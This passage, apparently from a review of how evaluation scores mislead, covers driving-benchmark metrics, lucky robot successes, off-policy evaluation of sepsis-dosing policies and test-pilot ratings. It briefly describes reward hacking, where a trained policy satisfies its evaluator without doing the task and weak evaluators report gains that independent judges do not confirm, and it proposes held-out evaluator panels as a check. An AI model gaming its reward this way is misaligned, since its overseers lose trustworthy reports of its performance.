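Each pair in the main test contained a human path and an alternative from a fixed collection, and the task was to pick the better one. EPDMS matched the human annotator's choice in 41.4% of the 1,166 test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 and 76.0% for a smaller vision-language model that the team had trained for the task.

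EPDMS agreed with people less than half the time, but Song and colleagues had deliberately chosen pairs of paths on which disagreement was likely. In 503 of these pairs, the paths differed only in progress and the human path made less, so EPDMS had to prefer the alternative. The annotator preferred the human path in 304 of the 503, so EPDMS could not have agreed on more than 40% of them. The overall agreement rate shows that the formula fails on a recognisable kind of scene, but not how often such scenes occur in ordinary driving.

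One author, who had more than five years of research experience in the field, labelled the whole test set and dropped pairs that were too ambiguous. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed with the labels.

The trained judge's 76.0% is also lower than the 78.2% that always choosing the human path would have scored, since the annotator preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The judge did not know which path was the human one, but all its training labels favoured the human path in pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, so it may have learned partly to recognise human driving. Reversing the order of the two paths also changed its answer in about 18% of pairs.

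GPT-5's 55.2% result is more encouraging than it looks, because it came from a general prompt. On the progress-only pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator 82% of the time once its instructions included points from the annotator's guideline, which the annotator had refined while labelling. Much as at the cooling plants, the expert discovered rules by working through cases and could then write them down, and an automated judge could apply many of them.

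### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

Some faults are in the code, where people are less likely to look than in the weights and thresholds. Bench2Drive, a popular test that runs driving policies through 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, publishes a comfort score alongside its main driving score. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran eight policies and found that comfort had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time a car stood still.

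The score divides each drive into one-second segments. A segment counts as comfortable if six measures of acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) all stay within limits. The limits come from another benchmark, nuPlan, whose developers set them using human driving recorded ten times a second, with angles in radians. CARLA records twenty times a second and uses degrees. Bench2Drive's code did not adjust for either difference, which doubled the measured jerk and multiplied the turning rates by about 57. As a result, almost every segment with a moving car failed, while a stationary car passed.

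The two policies with the highest comfort scores stood still for nearly half the time and had the lowest driving scores. They got stuck, and the comfort metric counted every second they were stuck as comfortable.

Correcting the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stopped car was still credited with comfortable seconds. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal distances instead of seconds, so that a car earned no credit while stationary. The correlation fell to 0.06. In the new ranking, a policy called Orion rose from seventh place to first, and one called SimLingo fell from third place to last.

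They point out that the low correlation is not independent evidence for the new score, since they designed the score to remove the link with standing still. As a separate check, they compared comfort with speed, assuming that faster driving is usually less comfortable. The correlation between comfort and speed relative to traffic was −0.41 with the old score and −0.69 with the new one. This suggests that the new score is better, but eight policies are too few to be sure.

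The old comfort score's correlation of −0.73 with the main driving score also wrongly suggested that a policy had to drive harshly to drive well. With the new score, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two after allowing for speed. A team that believed the original numbers might have accepted a rough ride as necessary for good driving. Anyone who watched a few of the drives rated most comfortable would have seen that the cars were making no progress.

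### Four seconds of driving and a whole route

EPDMS is an open-loop score. The policy plans from a recording, and the other cars keep to their recorded paths whatever the policy does. In a closed-loop test such as Bench2Drive, the policy drives, other road users react to it, and its mistakes affect what happens next. Open-loop tests take much less compute, so it matters whether the same policies score best on both.

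Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight driving policies that had been through both kinds of test. They used the older PDMS, which has fewer terms than EPDMS, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human one, did far worse. Among seven policies, the one that stayed closest to the human path had the second-lowest closed-loop score.

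Even with a rank correlation of 0.90, the policy with the best open-loop score did not drive best. Its driving score was 6.1 points below the highest, a gap close to the variation of about 5 points that Wang and colleagues report between runs of the same policy. SafeDrive was a clearer mismatch, coming third on PDMS and fifth in the closed-loop test. It had the best scores of the eight policies for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance.

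Wang and colleagues think that SafeDrive drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. This does not fit their data very well. By their own account, the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and does not deduct it from the driving score. SafeDrive also had the third-highest progress of the eight policies, ahead of two that beat it in the closed-loop test. Small errors that build up over a route could be the cause instead. A car that is slightly slow loses little in four seconds, but over several minutes it may miss a green light and get stuck behind other traffic. The study compares published averages, so it cannot test this explanation.

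The closed-loop score can also mislead. Bench2Drive's default controller turns a planned path into steering commands, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it sometimes discards the policy's steering and aims at the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When they prevented this on ten routes, the score of one policy, UniAD, fell from 53 to 20, while that of another, VAD, stayed at 52. The original scores had made the two look equally good, although the controller had been doing much of UniAD's steering. It is worth checking whether anything besides the policy was steering before trusting a closed-loop result.

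### Good endings by luck

Scores that depend mainly on how a rollout ends can reward luck. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn videos of real robots into simulated scenes and use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score how policies perform in them. They give the model the video frames and the positions of the objects and the robot, and it scores the progress in each frame. The rollout's score is the average over the last 30% of frames. They report that this average agrees well with people's progress scores.

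A robot arm might reach for a carrot, miss it, and knock it onto the plate while pulling back. The carrot is on the plate in the final frames, so the rollout could score as highly as one where the arm picked it up and placed it there. A person watching the whole video would notice the difference.

Whether to count lucky successes depends on what the success rate is used for. If the arm knocks the carrot onto the plate by luck in 5% of rollouts, a success rate that includes them correctly predicts how often the carrot will end up on the plate in the same scene. That rate may be badly wrong for a glass, or for a plate a little further away. Counting lucky successes during training may also teach the policy to knock things.

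Jangir and colleagues also ask people to compare pairs of videos without knowing which policy each one shows, and to explain each choice in writing. They have collected more than 8,500 such comparisons of six policies, and found that asking for a reason made the judgements more accurate. The reasons also help in checking a score, because if several people independently write that the arm hit the object by accident, they have probably found something the formula leaves out.

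### What happens when policies are chosen or trained by the score

Even simply choosing the highest-scoring policy makes its score less reliable. Suppose a team is choosing between ten equally good policies, and the evaluator has a fixed error for each one, typically about 5 points up or down. The policy with the largest upward error will get the highest score, which will be about 8 points too high on average. With a hundred candidates, it will be about 13 points too high. More rollouts do not help, because the errors are fixed.

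Training searches far more thoroughly than selection does, which is what makes reward hacking possible. Wan and colleagues therefore set different requirements for four uses of a score:

| Use of the score | Where the rollouts or policies come from | What the evaluator needs | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | A fixed collection, made without the score | Low average error, with false passes and false fails counted separately | The policy learns from failures |
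| Ranking policies | Policies made without the score | Low average error and accurate values | The wrong version goes into use |
| Training reward | A policy that is searching for high scores | No reachable behaviour that scores well by mistake | The policy satisfies the evaluator without doing the task |
| Approving actions during a run | A policy that is searching for high scores | The same, within milliseconds | Damage to the robot |

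Most of the published evidence covers only the first two uses. Wan and colleagues found no measured agreement rate for rollouts produced by searching for the evaluator's mistakes. For language models, researchers have measured how long training on a learned reward improves the true objective before starting to worsen it. They have also shown that a weak evaluator can report gains that independent judges do not confirm, and that the gap grows as training continues. When the survey's search closed in July 2026, nobody had made the same measurements for robots.

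A milder example is a driving policy whose training concentrated on one part of its score. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to rate possible speeds by how close they would bring the car to other road users. On a hard version of the NAVSIM benchmark, the planner's overall score (EPDMS) rose from 31.9 to 38.0. But in the first stage of the test, progress fell from 84.5 to 78.2 and one of the two comfort terms fell from 76.4 to 37.8.

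The car did avoid more collisions, so this is not reward hacking. But many passengers would want to know that the ride became rougher in exchange, and the total score barely shows it. Comfort counts for only 2 parts in 16, so halving the comfort score lowers the weighted average by less than 5 points. An expert might well accept the safer car, or might equally ask for a version that is safer without being so rough.

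To find out whether a gain is real, Wan and colleagues suggest keeping some evaluators out of training. The team scores the first and last versions of a policy with the evaluator that trained it, and then with a panel of evaluators that played no part. The useful number is

share of the gain confirmed = gain according to the panel ÷ gain according to the training evaluator

If the training evaluator's success rate rises from 50% to 80% and the panel's rises from 48% to 57%, the panel confirms 9 of the 30 percentage points gained, or 30%. A negative ratio means the panel thinks the policy got worse. The team should report both gains with the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the training gain is small. During training, the team can also give the panel rollouts that the training evaluator passed and record how many the panel rejects.

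The check works only if the panel's members make different mistakes from one another. A panel of FailBench's detectors, for example, could easily confirm a false gain on contact-rich assembly, where they all performed poorly. An expert who watches a sample of the rollouts would be a better addition than another model given the same images.

Training a policy also makes earlier measurements of its evaluator out of date. Some evaluators come with a margin of error, which developers set from rollouts with known outcomes so that, for example, 95% of later results should fall inside it. This guarantee depends on later rollouts resembling the earlier ones, but training changes the rollouts. A team that has measured an evaluator's false passes and false fails should therefore label a new sample of rollouts after each round of training, by the same standard as before.

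### Signs that a score is wrong

None of these signs proves that a formula is faulty, but each is a good reason to look at the rollouts before trusting the number.

- A trusted controller or a skilled person scores badly. Score them first, before any new policy, and find out which terms cost them marks.
- A policy that could not possibly be good scores well. On the ten Bench2Drive routes, a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant speed and steered towards the route scored 49, within five points of UniAD and VAD.
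- The score follows something easy to measure that nobody cares about, such as time spent idle or the length of the rollout.
- The order of the policies depends on an arbitrary setting. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tried dividing routes into 10, 20 and 50 parts instead of 100 and got the same order each time, which is reassuring.
- Every policy gets almost the same mark on a term. All eight policies in the open-loop comparison scored at least 99.9 for comfort, so that term could not affect their order, however much passengers might care about it.
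- The total goes up while one of its parts drops sharply.
- The score keeps rising during training, but evaluators that played no part in the training see little improvement.
- Experts who disagree with the score keep giving the same reason. Scattered reasons could just be noise, but a repeated one can often become a new term or test.

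## Checking scores estimated from past data

Most of the checks so far require running the new policy, on the real system or in a simulator, and observing what happens. Doctors cannot do that with an untested rule for dosing critically ill patients. The usual example is sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Every few hours, doctors decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Experts still disagree about the best doses. Off-policy evaluation can score a new dosing policy from the records of past patients. The result looks like any other score, even though nobody has used the policy to treat a patient.

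The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that they trained it on data from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care in Boston. The software divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The return is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. The developers estimated that the AI Clinician did much better than the doctors.

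### Importance sampling

One way to make such an estimate is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and count them more heavily. Let π_b(a|s) be the probability that the doctors chose treatment a in state s, and π_e(a|s) the probability that the new policy would. Patient n gets a weight that multiplies the ratios for every decision in the stay:

wₙ = π_e(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀) × π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × … × π_e(a_T|s_T)/π_b(a_T|s_T)

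With Gₙ as the patient's return, the estimated value of the new policy over N patients is

V = (1/N) × Σ wₙGₙ

Suppose a hospital stay has two treatment decisions, and doctors gave the treatment the new policy recommends to half of similar patients at the first and a quarter at the second. A patient who received both recommended treatments has a weight of 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8, and so also represents seven similar patients who received something else. If the new policy recommends only one treatment at each decision, any patient whose doctor departed from it even once has a weight of zero.

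Over a long stay, few patients receive the treatment the policy recommends at every step. If doctors chose the recommended treatment 70% of the time, independently at each step, only about 1% of patients with 13 decisions would match the policy throughout, and each would have a weight of about 100. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, counted the matches for a sepsis policy they had learned from MIMIC-III. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had nonzero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Only 167 patients had nonzero weight even under a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice.

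With so few patients, the formula above gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V = Σ wₙGₙ ÷ Σ wₙ

This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but introduces some bias. It also hides the warning, because a plausible-looking estimate of 40 can depend on the same 25 people. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-authored this 2018 paper, so they knew about the problem.

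### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matches by joining pieces of different patients' stays. Each record covers one step and has four parts: the state x, the treatment a, the reward r and the next state x′. The method estimates q(x, a), the return to expect after giving treatment a in state x and following the new policy from then on. It starts with q = 0 everywhere and repeats two steps:

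1. For every record, calculate a target, y = r + γ × q(x′, π_e(x′)), where π_e(x′) is the treatment the new policy would choose next.
2. Fit a new q that predicts these targets from x and a.

After enough rounds to cover the longest stay, the estimate is the average of q over the patients' first states and the treatments the new policy would choose in them.

The simplest fit averages the targets of records with the same treatment and a similar state. Suppose the new policy gives fluid when blood pressure is low and nothing when it is normal, and each step that ends in low pressure has a reward of −1. Four records show fluid given at low pressure. In three of them the pressure returned to normal and stayed there without treatment, and in the fourth it stayed low. With γ = 1, the first round gives q(low, fluid) = −1/4. In the second round, the fourth record's target is −1 − 0.25, so q(low,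 fluid) becomes −0.31, and it settles at −1/3 after further rounds. This method works even if no patient followed the new policy from start to finish.

The method still needs similar records at every step. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that counts a situation without any similar record as zero. Rewards in the paper's intensive-care test run from −1 to 0, so a complete lack of similar records would count as the best possible outcome.

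### What both methods take for granted

Overlap means that doctors sometimes gave the treatment in question to patients like these. If they never did, more records of the same kind will not help. Steier describes a coefficient that measures how well old data cover the situations a new policy would reach. When it is infinite, no amount of data can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. Learned policies can easily recommend treatments that the data do not cover. Gottesman and colleagues trained policies in 2018 that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had almost no track record, looked better.

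A hidden confounder is something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the state. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) describe a likely one in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*. Their policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, but doctors had given them only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. They point out that families often decide to stop extraordinary measures after talking to the doctors, and the data did not include those decisions. In such records, going without vasopressors precedes death partly because everyone already expected the patient to die.

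No statistical test can show that the data include every confounder, so someone who knows the ward has to judge. Software can also lose information when it summarises the data. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated both steps with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time.

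The records must also be right about what happened and when. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) note that a patient's blood pressure can plunge and recover on vasopressors within one four-hour block. The summary of that block may then show a doctor giving vasopressors to someone with normal blood pressure.

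### A policy that never treats anyone

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues compared their learned policy with the doctors' policy, a policy that chose treatments at random, and a policy that never gave fluid or vasopressors. The policy that never gave either treatment scored highest under one form of weighted importance sampling.

Importance sampling can overestimate a policy's survival rate when the past data includes no severely ill patients treated as the policy would treat them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill. Doctors treat half of them, and 95% survive with or without treatment. The other 400 are severely ill, doctors treat them all, and 60% survive. Overall survival is 81%. To evaluate a policy of never treating, importance sampling can use only the 300 untreated patients, all of them mildly ill and each with a weight of 2. The weighted estimate is 95% survival. If every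 severely ill patient would die untreated, the policy's true survival rate is 57%.

A different estimator, which also used a model of how patients' states change, ranked the learned policy highest instead. But that model was far too optimistic. With the discount and average stay in these data, the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50, yet the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. A quick calculation of the score for a perfect result can expose an impossible estimate.

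Some studies avoid these estimators and plot mortality against the difference between the dose doctors gave and the dose the policy recommends. A U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero seems to show that patients do best when doctors agree with the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for random treatment and for no treatment, and both of those plots were also U-shaped. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones, so every policy looked much like no treatment. An expert who sees such a curve should ask for the same plot for no treatment.

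### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues found the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of 500 runs, never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors' policy. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to patients whose treatment differed greatly from the AI Clinician's recommendation, so deaths among difficult patients counted against the doctors but not against the AI Clinician.

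They also rebuilt the system from its description, using hourly data on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during several hours when blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the example came from a different model than the AI Clinician, trained on different patients, and that a single example proves nothing. The real doctors had also left that patient's blood pressure at about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They are right that the example is little evidence about the AI Clinician.

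The AI Clinician's developers agreed that never treating scored well only because the estimate looked at the healthiest patients, but denied that their system benefited in the same way. It recommends more vasopressor on average than the doctors gave, so it is not a policy of doing nothing. This answers only part of the objection, because the estimate could still depend on a small and unusual group of patients whose doctors happened to agree with the software.

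As evidence of overlap, the reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. That threshold is low, because a treatment that doctors chose 5% of the time multiplies a patient's weight by 20, and two such steps multiply it by 400. The reply also reports that simulating the doctors' policy gave a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This supports the model of how patients' states change, but only tests it on treatments the doctors chose.

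The two sides disagreed less about deployment than their tone suggests. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly and needed prospective testing (tests on new patients). Medical Xpress (2023) reported that clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of a decision aid built on the AI Clinician, worried that the software lacked more holistic data about the patient. If doctors used such information to choose treatments, it is also a hidden confounder in the estimate.

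In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician's safety by defining four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. Checking for specific dangerous recommendations is useful because it does not depend on the policy's estimated value.

In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London announced plans for hospital trials. Two observational studies followed. The first, described in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, is a passive evaluation in working intensive care units, which Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists as enrolling. In the second, *AI Clinician XP2*, senior doctors were to evaluate the system running in real time, with 64 participants planned. It was due to finish in June 2023,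 but the registry entry dates from February of that year and gives the status as unknown. Neither design would show whether following the system's advice saves lives. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, still lists a lack of prospective studies showing outcomes among the limits of AI models for sepsis.

### Finding the records that carry an estimate

An expert cannot read thousands of patient records, but may be able to read six. Gottesman and colleagues proposed in 2020 to pick them by influence, which is how much the estimate changes when one record is left out:

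influence of record j = estimate without j − estimate with all records

relative influence = |influence of j| ÷ |estimate with all records|

In fitted Q-evaluation, removing a record changes the average for similar situations, and the change passes back to every earlier state that leads to them. Gottesman and colleagues derived exact formulas for this, so nobody has to repeat the evaluation thousands of times. For ordinary importance sampling, where the unit is a patient's whole stay, the formula is short:

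influence of patient j = (V − wⱼGⱼ) ÷ (N − 1)

Suppose 99 patients each contribute 0.5 to the sum, and one patient has a weight of 40 and a return of 1. The estimate is (99 × 0.5 + 40)/100 = 0.895. Without that patient, it is 49.5/99 = 0.5. The patient's influence is therefore −0.395, or 44% of the estimate in magnitude. Each of the other patients has an influence of less than half a percent of the estimate.

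Weighted importance sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If 99 patients each have a weight of 1 and a return of 0.5, and one patient has a weight of 40 and a return of 1, the weighted estimate is 89.5/139 = 0.64. Leaving out the heavily weighted patient changes it by 22%. All 100 patients have nonzero weights, so counting the patients with nonzero weights would not show the problem. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², gives about 11.

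The full procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the estimate and the relative influence of every record.
2. If no record exceeds a threshold, which Gottesman and colleagues set at 5%, treat the estimate as stable. It can still be wrong for other reasons.
3. Look for dead ends, which are influential records that lead to a situation where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next. If there is one, the data cannot support an evaluation, and no expert is needed to reject it. The dead end also shows what data to collect.
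4. Show the remaining influential records to an expert, with the measurements before and after. The question is whether this is what usually happens to such a patient after such a treatment. When a run of consecutive records has the same influence, one of them is enough.
5. If the expert finds all of them representative, accept the estimate. If not, correct or remove the faulty records and recalculate, restrict the estimate to patients whose starting states do not depend on them, or reject it.

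Dead ends appear only in versions of fitted Q-evaluation that compare similar records. Which records are most influential also depends on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three forms of importance sampling to the same simulated data, each form had a different set of five most influential patients. A team that changes its estimator therefore has to repeat the review.

Whether a patient exceeds the 5% threshold also depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose survival counts +100 and death −100, the estimate is 5, and removing one patient changes it by 0.3. That is a 6% change, so the patient is flagged. If survival instead counts 1 and death 0, the same estimate becomes 0.525 and the change becomes 0.0015, or about 0.3%, so the patient is not flagged. It is safer to also check whether removing the record would change which policy looks better.

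### Four simulated cases and one real one

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simulator of tumour growth, where the true value is known. The policy they evaluated gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped until month 30. The data came from a policy that mostly did the same but sometimes chose at random.

| Case | Data | Records above 5% | Error of the estimate | Conclusion |
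|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many records, predictable responses | None | Under 1% | Accept |
| 2 | Fewer records, predictable responses | A sequence that ends in a dead end | 38% | Reject without an expert |
| 3 | Somewhat unpredictable responses | Several, all typical of the treatment | 8% | Accept after review |
| 4 | More unpredictable responses | Extreme outliers | 23% | Reject after review |

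The procedure separated the two better estimates from the two worse ones, but these are only four illustrations. No clinician reviewed the last two; Gottesman and colleagues judged what an expert would conclude. In Case 3, the estimate passed the review but was still 8% off, which may be more than the difference between two good policies.

The test on real data used patients with dangerously low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. The policy copied the most common treatment among the 50 most similar situations in one set of 346 stays. Fitted Q-evaluation then scored the policy on another 346 stays with 6,863 records. Six records exceeded the threshold, and an intensive-care doctor working with the team reviewed them.

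One record had a 29% influence on the estimate. It showed a large, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure just before and after. The doctor concluded that the reading was a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. The team replaced it with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, and the record no longer stood out. During data preparation, each state was assigned the lowest pressure since the previous decision, so a single false low reading would always be kept, which made such an error more likely to matter.

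Another record showed a patient suddenly deteriorating but receiving treatment only at the next step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier also removed that record's high influence.

Both corrections are plausible, but nobody could check them against what had happened. If the dip in pressure was real, the original record correctly showed a patient recovering without treatment, and replacing the reading deleted evidence. The test also had no known true value to compare the estimates with, so it shows that the method can lead an expert to suspicious records, but not that the corrected estimate was more accurate. A team repeating the exercise could have the expert judge each record without knowing which way a correction would move the score.

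### Errors spread over many records

Influence analysis tests one record at a time, so it works best when a few records cause the error. It can miss other errors, as the example of never treating anyone shows. The estimate of 95% survival in that example comes from 300 equally weighted patients. Leaving out one who died raises it to 95.3%, a relative influence of about 0.3%, and leaving out a survivor changes it even less. Every record is accurate and none has an influence near 5%, but the estimate may be 38 percentage points too high.

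Hidden confounding has the same effect. If families' decisions to stop treatment are missing from hundreds of records, each record shifts the estimate slightly and none looks strange on its own. The same goes for a clock error that affects a whole ward, since removing one record leaves the same error in all the others.

An expert can still help by answering other questions. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) suggests asking experts how the data came about, how much confounding is likely, and where an experiment would be possible. In a hospital, a doctor could list the reasons for choosing or withholding a treatment, and the team could check whether each one appears in the state. If an important reason is missing, reviewing more individual records will not fix the estimate.

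### Recent work on these estimates

One response to unreliable weights is to use a deliberately cautious figure. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, cap each weight at a limit τ and calculate a lower bound on the policy's value. With z = min(w, τ) × return, n patients and an allowed error probability δ, the bound is

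mean of z − √(2 ln(2/δ) × variance of z ÷ (n − 1)) − 7 × (largest possible z) × ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(n − 1))

The bound requires that returns not be negative, so that capping a weight can only lower the estimate, and that the team choose τ on separate data. In the example with one heavy patient, setting τ = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.505 − 0.014 − 0.087 = 0.40. If the doctors' policy scored 0.6, the raw estimate of 0.895 would suggest a large improvement, but the bound would not support switching.

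Kiyohara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated film recommender with 800 familiar films and 200 that were missing from the old data. Policies trained with the bound almost always stayed above 95% of the old policy's performance, while the standard methods often fell below it. But the policies trained with the bound hardly ever recommended the new films. In medicine, too, a policy that stays close to current practice is easier to evaluate from records but has less room to improve on it. The bound also doesn't protect against hidden confounders, because it assumes that the weights are right.

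The most direct recent test comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their software finds the 100 most similar past situations, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. They used weighted importance sampling to score it on 6,928 patients whose records it had not used. The return combined survival with smaller rewards for changes in organ function.

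| Patients | Software's value minus doctors' value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Severe organ failure | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Abnormal results in many organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

The overall score clearly favours the software. In three of the four groups of complex cases, the software scores below the doctors, although the interval for each difference includes zero. Comparison with less complex patients gives stronger evidence that the software does relatively worse on complex cases. Its advantage was significantly smaller where plausible treatments differed widely and where many organ systems were abnormal.

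Even the overall figure warrants some doubt. Patients in the training data had an average of 30 four-hour blocks, and the software matched the doctors' fluid decisions 67.6% of the time. If matches were independent, fewer than one patient in 100,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout a stay of that length. Matches probably cluster in some patients, and some methods can use partial matches, but the effective sample size is still the first number to ask for.

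Sivaraman and colleagues then compared the software with expert judgement. Five intensive-care specialists, who did not see its advice, rated every possible treatment for six complex cases. Doctors without the software's help chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed its advice. Two quite different methods therefore found the software weaker in complex cases, although six deliberately difficult cases cannot overturn an average over thousands of patients, and the panel's ratings are not survival rates. A hospital relying on the overall score alone would have missed this weakness. An expert would have good reason to reject the software's advice for complex cases while accepting the score for other patients.

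## Getting an expert judgement that can stand against a score

The five specialists who rated treatments for complex sepsis cases did not see the software's advice, which is one reason to take their ratings seriously. If an expert has already read a policy's score, knows it is the new version and has watched only a few rollouts, nobody can tell how much of their opinion comes from the policy's behaviour, even if they are just as knowledgeable. People in aviation have dealt with this problem for more than half a century, because they rely partly on test pilots' opinions to judge whether an aircraft's controls are good enough.

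### The test pilot's scale

Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, set out a ten-point scale for test pilots. Forty years later it was still the international standard, according to a NASA review by Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*. The pilot flies a defined task, such as a landing, and then answers three questions in order:

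1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then uses short descriptions to choose a number within the group:

| Rating | Faults in the aircraft | What the pilot has to do |
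|---|---|---|
| 1 | None that matter | No extra effort for desired performance |
| 2 | Negligible | No extra effort for desired performance |
| 3 | Mildly unpleasant | Minimal extra effort for desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying | Moderate extra effort for desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable | Considerable extra effort for adequate performance |
| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable | Extensive extra effort for adequate performance |
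| 7 | Major | Cannot reach adequate performance, but control is not in doubt |
| 8 | Major | Considerable extra effort to stay in control |
| 9 | Major | Intense extra effort to stay in control |
| 10 | Major | Will lose control during part of the task |

Cooper and Harper use "compensation" to mean the extra physical and mental work a pilot does to make up for an aircraft's faults. Engineers define "desired" and "adequate" performance before the flight, for example as distances from the intended touchdown point. They also make the task hard enough to expose faults. In one common test, the aircraft approaches to one side of the runway, so the pilot has to correct its path before landing. Bailey and colleagues also recommend a time limit, because a pilot in a poor aircraft can otherwise slow down until its faults no longer show.

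An expert judging a control policy usually just watches it, and doesn't feel its faults directly as a test pilot would. The closest equivalent in aviation is automated flight, for which Bailey and colleagues recommend that pilots fly the same tasks by hand, take over partway through an automated run, and take over when the automation fails. Operators could do the same with a cooling policy to learn whether it leaves the plant in a state they can manage.

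### Ratings beside measurements

Engineers have often tried to replace the pilot's judgement of an aircraft with a measurement. One difficulty is that pilots adapt. A pilot can often fly a poor aircraft as precisely as a good one by working harder, but then has less attention left for navigation, the radio or an emergency. Measured performance is the same in both aircraft, although one is much less suitable.

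Measuring the pilot's effort does not solve this, because no instrument records all of it. Counting control movements can even give the wrong answer. Bailey and colleagues report that as an aircraft's response to the controls becomes more delayed, pilots make smaller inputs to avoid overcorrecting. The count therefore falls and the aircraft appears to have improved, even though the pilots rate it worse.

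A handling test produces a rating, the pilot's comments and the measured performance. The measurements show whether the pilot met the standard. The comments show what to fix, and whether the pilot's objection was about the aircraft or something else, such as an unrealistic simulator. Cooper and Harper advise recording comments during the flight or immediately after it, because pilots forget details. If a pilot later wants to change a rating, the reason may be worth knowing.

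### How far pilots agree

Pilots can disagree widely about the same aircraft. In one programme that Bailey and colleagues describe, some aircraft rolled very abruptly when the pilot moved the controls. All the pilots could achieve the desired performance by flying smoothly. Some rated these aircraft a 4, because the extra effort was moderate, and others rated them a 7, because they thought the abruptness had to be fixed.

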